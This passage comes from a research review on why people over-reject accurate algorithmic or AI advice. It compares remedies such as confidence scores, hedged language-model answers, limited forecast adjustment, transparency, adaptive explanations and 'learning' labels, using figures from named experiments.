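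In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a chart showing how much each fact about a person contributed to the model's prediction. The chart did not lead people to rely on the model more when it was more confident. But only nine people saw it, so this is weak evidence that such explanations never help.

A confidence score could also make people reject good advice. Suppose that, in a choice between two answers, seeing the score leads people to reject 35% of an AI's wrong answers instead of 15%, but also 25% of its right ones instead of 15%. If these rates stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, the score would lead to more correct decisions only if the AI was right less than two thirds of the time. With a more accurate AI, the score would cause people to reject more additional right answers than wrong ones.

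### Language models that express uncertainty

Language models can express uncertainty in words, which ordinary users may find easier to understand than a probability. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and some of these people saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and were more accurate. Accuracy seems to have improved because people followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

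Without such cues, people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can therefore help people judge which answers to trust without saying why the model might be wrong, as long as its wording reflects how likely an error is.

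In two other studies, both mentioned by Anthis and colleagues, researchers marked the doubtful parts of an answer. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) used colour to highlight information in a search tool that a language model might have got wrong, and people spotted more of the errors and made more accurate decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2024) found that programmers gained nothing from seeing which pieces of code the model had been least likely to generate, but worked faster when the highlights marked code that a programmer was likely to need to change. A model may give similar probabilities to two equally good names for a variable, so its uncertainty about what to write next is a poor guide to where the mistakes are.

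Expressions of uncertainty help people judge which advice to follow only if the model is wrong more often when it hedges. Suppose a model hedges on a third of its answers, and a user is right 75% of the time on her own. If the model is right 90% of the time when it sounds sure and 60% when it hedges, she will be right 80% of the time if she always follows it and 85% if she relies on herself whenever it hedges. If the model hedges at random and is right 80% of the time whether or not it hedges, relying on herself when it hedges lowers her accuracy to about 78%. A developer who adds cautious phrases just to make a model seem modest could therefore cause over-rejection.

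### Having users look for weaknesses

Designers could let users find an AI's weaknesses for themselves instead of telling them. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. Participants judged ten reviews with its help, then eight in a "debugging" exercise, then ten more. In the exercise, they corrected the highlights and said whether the AI was right, then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

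People who did the exercise relied on the AI less afterwards and did worse:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Good advice accepted after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Right first answer kept against bad advice | 64% | 61% |

The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews outside the exercise, so participants would have done much better by always following it. They became more likely to reject its correct advice but no more likely to reject its wrong advice.

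The exercise may not have caused the decline, though. When He and colleagues compared all four groups, including the control group, they found no significant differences in how reliance changed. The average participant spent 51 minutes on the study, so tiredness could also explain the fall in accuracy.

There are good reasons why the exercise might not have helped. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the exercise but only a fifth of the others, so it looked less accurate than it was. The tutorial on logic questions that He and colleagues tested in 2023 had the same problem. The researchers also determined at random whether the AI's advice in the exercise was correct, so participants had little chance of finding a pattern they could use later. The exercise mainly taught them that the AI and its highlights could be wrong, which is a reason to doubt the AI in general.

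He and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression is especially harmful. Reliance fell most clearly among people who saw the AI's worst cases first, but the effect of order was not statistically significant. A fairer test of the method would use an AI with a real and recognisable weakness, show its mistakes as often as they normally occur, and check whether people can predict new ones.

### Errors without a recognisable pattern

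Some aids err at random, and others err in a pattern that users cannot see. Bansal and colleagues point out that two cases may look identical to a person but differ in ways that affect the model's output. A doctor might find that a program fails on some patients and succeeds on others who seem just like them. Knowing why the program fails will not help her decide which advice to follow if she cannot tell which patients the problem affects.

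The user can then only follow the aid always or never. The operator in the example can be right at most 86% of the time with an aid that is 86% accurate and errs at random, but up to 92% of the time with an equally accurate aid that fails mostly in shadow. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that a predictable aid can even be more useful than a more accurate one. However, to do better with the predictable aid than with one that is 90% accurate and errs at random, the operator would have to recognise shadow correctly in more than eight out of nine scenes.

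Giving a cause for random errors can do some harm. Suppose an aid is right 86% of the time, in shadow or out of it, but the experimenters tell the operator that shadows confuse it. If she then relies on herself in shadow, her accuracy falls from 86% to just under 85%. The loss is small because she is nearly as accurate as the aid, but it would be larger if the aid were much better than she was.

Language models may be particularly hard to predict because their strengths and weaknesses differ so much from people's. Anthis and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see a model handle one task often cannot judge how it will do on another. But a system can be predictable without resembling a person. Their example is a calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people know when to use one.

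Few researchers have compared different patterns of errors, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026). Anthis and colleagues propose separating two things that might put people off an AI: errors unlike those a person would make, and errors whose pattern is hard to notice. Researchers could make a diagram tool fail either at random or in response to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, and tell some participants about the pattern. Anthis and colleagues expect a pattern that is hard to notice to put people off more than one that is merely unlike a person's.

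## Do other remedies reduce over-rejection better than explaining errors?

Developers sometimes cannot explain why a system errs, and users may not recognise the cases an explanation describes. Researchers have therefore tried remedies that leave the errors unexplained, such as letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts or telling them that it learns. No study of these remedies compares them with explaining errors, so ranking them requires comparing results from separate experiments. Most of the studies also tested only one system per task, usually one that was better than its users, so they cannot show whether a remedy helps people recognise a good system or makes them accept any system.

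### Letting people adjust the forecasts

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reasoned that people who reject an algorithm because it is bound to make mistakes might accept it if they could intervene when they suspected one. They asked 288 people to forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Everyone was told that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but not why. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus, up to $5.

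Of the participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them instead of their own. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% among those who could completely overrule ten of the 20 forecasts. Both of these groups made smaller errors than the first group because more of them used the model.

People seem to want some control, but not necessarily much. In a later experiment with more than 800 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to ten percentiles, 71% for five and 68% for two. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people did not use all the freedom they had. Those limited to two percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

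A tight limit also protects accuracy. If the model's average error is $E$ and nobody can move a forecast by more than $d$, then:

$$E-d \;\le\; \text{average error after adjustment} \;\le\; E+d$$

Limiting how far people can adjust a model's forecasts stops them from making a good model much worse, but it also stops them from improving a poor one by much. For example, someone whose own forecasts would be off by 22 percentiles might be allowed to adjust the model's forecasts by at most two. If the model is off by 17.5, her adjusted forecasts would be off by at most 19.5, so choosing the model is safe. If the model is off by 30, they would be off by at least 28, so she should have refused it.

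Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether letting people adjust a model's forecasts makes them accept a model that forecasts worse than they do. But in a supplementary experiment, people also preferred to use a non-expert previous participant's forecasts when they could modify them. The appeal of adjustment therefore extends to human forecasts, and it may not depend much on how good the adviser is.

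Greater use of a model does not always make forecasts more accurate either. In an experiment in an earlier version of the paper, 1,040 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The option to overrule ten forecasts raised the share choosing the model from 47% to 77%, but this group's forecasts were about as inaccurate as those of people who could not change any. Some people in the group that could overrule forecasts made large changes to them.

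In all these experiments, people chose before seeing the model make any errors. The final experiment is closer to the problem of over-rejection. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to think it forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

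Adjustments can also improve results. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants override the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. The merchants may have known things about their customers that the algorithm did not, whereas Dietvorst's participants had only the information the model already used.

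### Showing people how the model works

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) directly compares adjustment with showing people a model's logic. In this preregistered online experiment, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Everyone learned that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. About half also saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered its predictions.

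Some participants had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or ignore them, while others could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles. The rest saw every prediction and could use it however they liked, so they did not have to choose whether to use the model.

| Group | Chose the model | Average error (bicycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not adjust | 51.1% | 128.3 |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 73.9% | 109.5 |
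| Could use predictions freely | no choice to make | 100.0 |
| Did not see the logic | 60.2% | 115.9 |
| Saw the logic | 63.9% | 108.8 |

Adjustment raised use of the model by 22.8 percentage points (p = .003), while showing its logic raised it by 3.7 points (p = .72). Adjustment also accounted for more of the variation in accuracy (partial eta squared .065 versus .010). Adjustment looks like the better remedy, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The 3.7-point estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way, so showing the logic could have had a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two effects is only borderline significant. Bohlen and colleagues estimate they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw from showing the logic.

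The charts also contained little information about the model's errors. A chart can show that warm weather raises the forecast without showing when the forecast is likely to be badly wrong. Participants saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them closely. The experiment tested one way of explaining a model, and provides little evidence on how adjustment would compare with a sentence like the one about shading.

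Bohlen and colleagues cite mixed earlier evidence on whether people accept an algorithm more readily when they understand how it works. Yeomans and colleagues found that people were less averse to an algorithm when they understood its reasoning, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple model whose workings they could see.

At the fashion company Tapestry, understanding an algorithm seems to have made employees reject it more. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment with the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half their decisions, they received recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the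 other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data along with promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand.

The two algorithms performed similarly, but when allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the recommendations from the one they could not interpret. They also did better with that algorithm. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, overruling the simple rule led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

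DeStefano and colleagues looked for the reasons in 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom were decision-makers. They call one reason "overconfident troubleshooting". When the simple rule made a surprising recommendation, allocators invented an explanation of how its inputs had caused an error, and overruled the recommendation. For example, an allocator might decide that a busy weekend had inflated the average. Allocators could not do this with the machine-learning model because they did not know how it produced its recommendations.

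This result fits poorly with the idea that explaining errors reduces over-rejection. The allocators already had too many reasons why the rule might be wrong, and they trusted those reasons too much. Dzindolet's students used a reason for errors to excuse the detector, perhaps because they heard it from an experimenter who was still offering the detector as an aid. The allocators found their own reasons while looking for grounds to disagree.

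The other reason was that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, which reassured allocators who could not check it themselves. DeStefano et al. attribute the result to both the colleagues' involvement and the difficulty of questioning the model. The experiment therefore compares the two algorithms directly but cannot isolate the effect of interpretability. To isolate it, the company would have had to give allocators the same recommendations with and without the rule behind them, and involve their colleagues equally in both cases. Colleagues' involvement could also reassure people about a poor model, unless those colleagues would have spotted its faults.

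### Giving reasons only when trust is low

An explanation of a recommendation might work better if people see it only when they are inclined to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from a list of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, answering each one before and after seeing its advice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

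In the experiment's adaptive version, when participants rated their trust below 5, the next recommendation came with a three- or four-sentence explanation that supported it but didn't mention why the AI might fail. At these moments of low trust, under-reliance was 13 to 31% lower than when participants never saw explanations, and final decisions were 10 to 19% more accurate. The combined rate of under-reliance and over-reliance also fell by 9 to 38%, so participants were not just accepting more recommendations regardless of whether they were correct.

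Always showing the explanations worked less well. On the science questions, when the AI's confidence scores matched its accuracy, people with low trust who always saw explanations rejected more correct advice than people who never saw them. Among doctors, constant explanations made final decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations met many misleading ones and stopped believing them. In two of the three settings, constant explanations helped when trust was low, but people relied on them too much the rest of the time.

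This experiment comes closest to testing both good and poor systems. Lay people were right 67% of the time on their own. One version of the AI was right 71% of the time, and the other was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence. Adaptive explanations improved decisions most with the less accurate, overconfident AI. People should not have followed that AI in every case, so the improvement means they got better at choosing when to follow it. The explanations, written by the language model GPT-4o, may have been more convincing for right answers than for wrong ones, which would have given people something to judge besides the AI's confidence.

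But the groups were small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each. The comparison also covers only moments of low trust, and the explanations could have changed who reached those moments and how often. Participants who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, which may have made them think harder. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking did not reduce under-reliance, but that delay came before people had a recommendation to consider.

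The method would be difficult to use outside a laboratory because it requires detecting when trust is low. Participants in the study reported their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from how the interaction had gone, but they could not reliably identify moments when it was low.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested something closer to an explanation of errors. When trust was above 8, some participants saw one or two reasons why the recommendation might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%. These reasons concerned a specific recommendation, whereas the shading explanation, which had raised trust, described the detector in general. Another group saw reasons why the recommendation might be wrong every time, regardless of trust. They do not report this group's low-trust results separately, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a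 sceptical user benefits more from hearing why the advice may be right or why it may be wrong.

### Telling people that the system learns

If people reject an algorithm because they expect it to repeat its mistakes, evidence that it learns should help. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, first confirmed that people have this expectation. They told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 and the algorithm's at 4.48, and they trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62).

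In the next experiment, some of the 400 participants saw only the 80% figure. Others saw a record of improvement, with 60% correct in the "first 3 months", 70% in the "first 6 months" and 80% in the "first year". This record raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00 (p = .001) but made no difference to trust in the psychologist (4.96 and 4.97), whom people already expected to learn.

Reich and colleagues treat this as a change in how people see the same performance, but the two records may not be equally good. If the figures are running averages and the number of cases was the same each month, the algorithm was right 80% of the time in months four to six and 90% in the second half of the year. Someone who read the figures this way had good reason to trust it more than an algorithm that was right 80% of the time throughout. If 80% was only its most recent accuracy, its record over the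 year was worse than a steady 80%, and greater trust makes sense only if the improvement is likely to continue.

In later experiments in the series, participants were rewarded for choosing the more accurate adviser, and evidence of learning affected their choices as well as their trust. Reich and colleagues also cite an experiment by Berger and colleagues in which people forecasting calls to a call centre relied on an algorithm more after watching it improve. In their own experiments, Reich and colleagues only described the improvement to participants.

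Labelling an algorithm as "learning" may be enough to reduce over-rejection. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who had money at stake in financial or healthcare tasks. Participants used algorithms with this label more than algorithms without it.

A label describing a system as learning is easy to add and hard for a user to check. Many systems learn while developers build them and then stay the same until the next update. Even a true label does not show how accurate the system is today. Suppose a user is right 75% of the time and an aid is right 65% of the time but improves by one percentage point a month. She should not switch to the aid for at least ten months, yet the label could lead her to switch now. If the label made people equally willing to use a system whatever its accuracy, it would have the same fault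 as the shading explanation.

### Presenting the algorithm as the usual choice

People may judge an algorithm's mistakes harshly because it is the newer method. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two studies with 1,199 participants in total, using invented cases about college admissions and loudspeaker inspection. They described either a person or an algorithm as the usual method, which had done the job for ten years, was used by about 85% of similar organisations, and would be hard to replace. Participants then read that either the person or the algorithm had made mistakes on a test, missing 16 of 30 students who had gone on to fail or 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers, depending on the case.

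At the end, participants recommended either a person or an algorithm for the next five years. The table shows how many still recommended the kind of decision-maker that had just made the errors.

| Case | Usual method | Recommended a person after a person erred | Recommended an algorithm after an algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Person | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
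| Loudspeakers | Person | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

The framing removed the preference for people in one case and reversed it in the other. But in the admissions case, it did so mostly by making participants less forgiving of the person. Support for a person who had erred fell by 37 points, while support for an algorithm that had erred rose by less than nine. Similarly, when participants rated how serious and worrying the admissions mistakes were on a six-point scale, the algorithm's rating fell only from 5.01 to 4.91, while the person's rose from 4.23 to 4.60.

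Rejecting the algorithm may not have been a mistake. Participants knew how only one of the two methods had performed, so nobody could tell which was more accurate. Ten years of widespread use is also some evidence that a method works, as Tariq and colleagues acknowledge, and participants may reasonably have considered it.

The algorithms were not very good either. The admissions algorithm found 14 of the failing students, whereas picking 30 of the 100 applications at random would find nine on average. Describing it as the usual method still increased support for it. Tariq and colleagues did not vary accuracy within either case, so they could not test whether the framing helps good algorithms more than bad ones. Participants also only advised imaginary organisations and did not have to rely on the algorithms themselves.

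### Putting the remedies in one experiment

Differences between the experiments make it hard to rank the remedies by effect size. Letting people adjust forecasts raised the share choosing a model by 21 to 44 percentage points, while feedback with scenario training cut the share rejecting a better aid by 55 points. The forecasters chose before seeing any errors, whereas operators in the target-detection experiments had worked through the task first. Without any remedy, the operators also rejected the aid more often than the forecasters rejected the model, which left more room for improvement.

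A fair comparison would use one task and randomly assign people to an explanation of errors, a limited right to overrule the aid, or neither. Half of each group would work with an aid that performs better than they do, and half with one that performs worse. Researchers could score each remedy by how much more it raised use of the better aid than use of the worse one. A remedy that raised use of both by 30 points would score zero.

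Such an experiment would have to be much larger than those in the 2003 paper. Researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% of one group and 75% of the other chose the aid. They would need roughly twice as many per group to detect a 15-point difference between two remedies' scores.

Researchers could also give some people both remedies, because an explanation may help someone who can overrule only some answers decide which to overrule. Suppose a detector is right on 90% of slides, a student has an 80% chance of being right on any slide, and she can replace 20 of the detector's answers with her own. If she picks the slides at random, she will lose two correct answers on average. If an accurate explanation leads her to 20 slides on which the detector is right only half the time, she will gain six on average.
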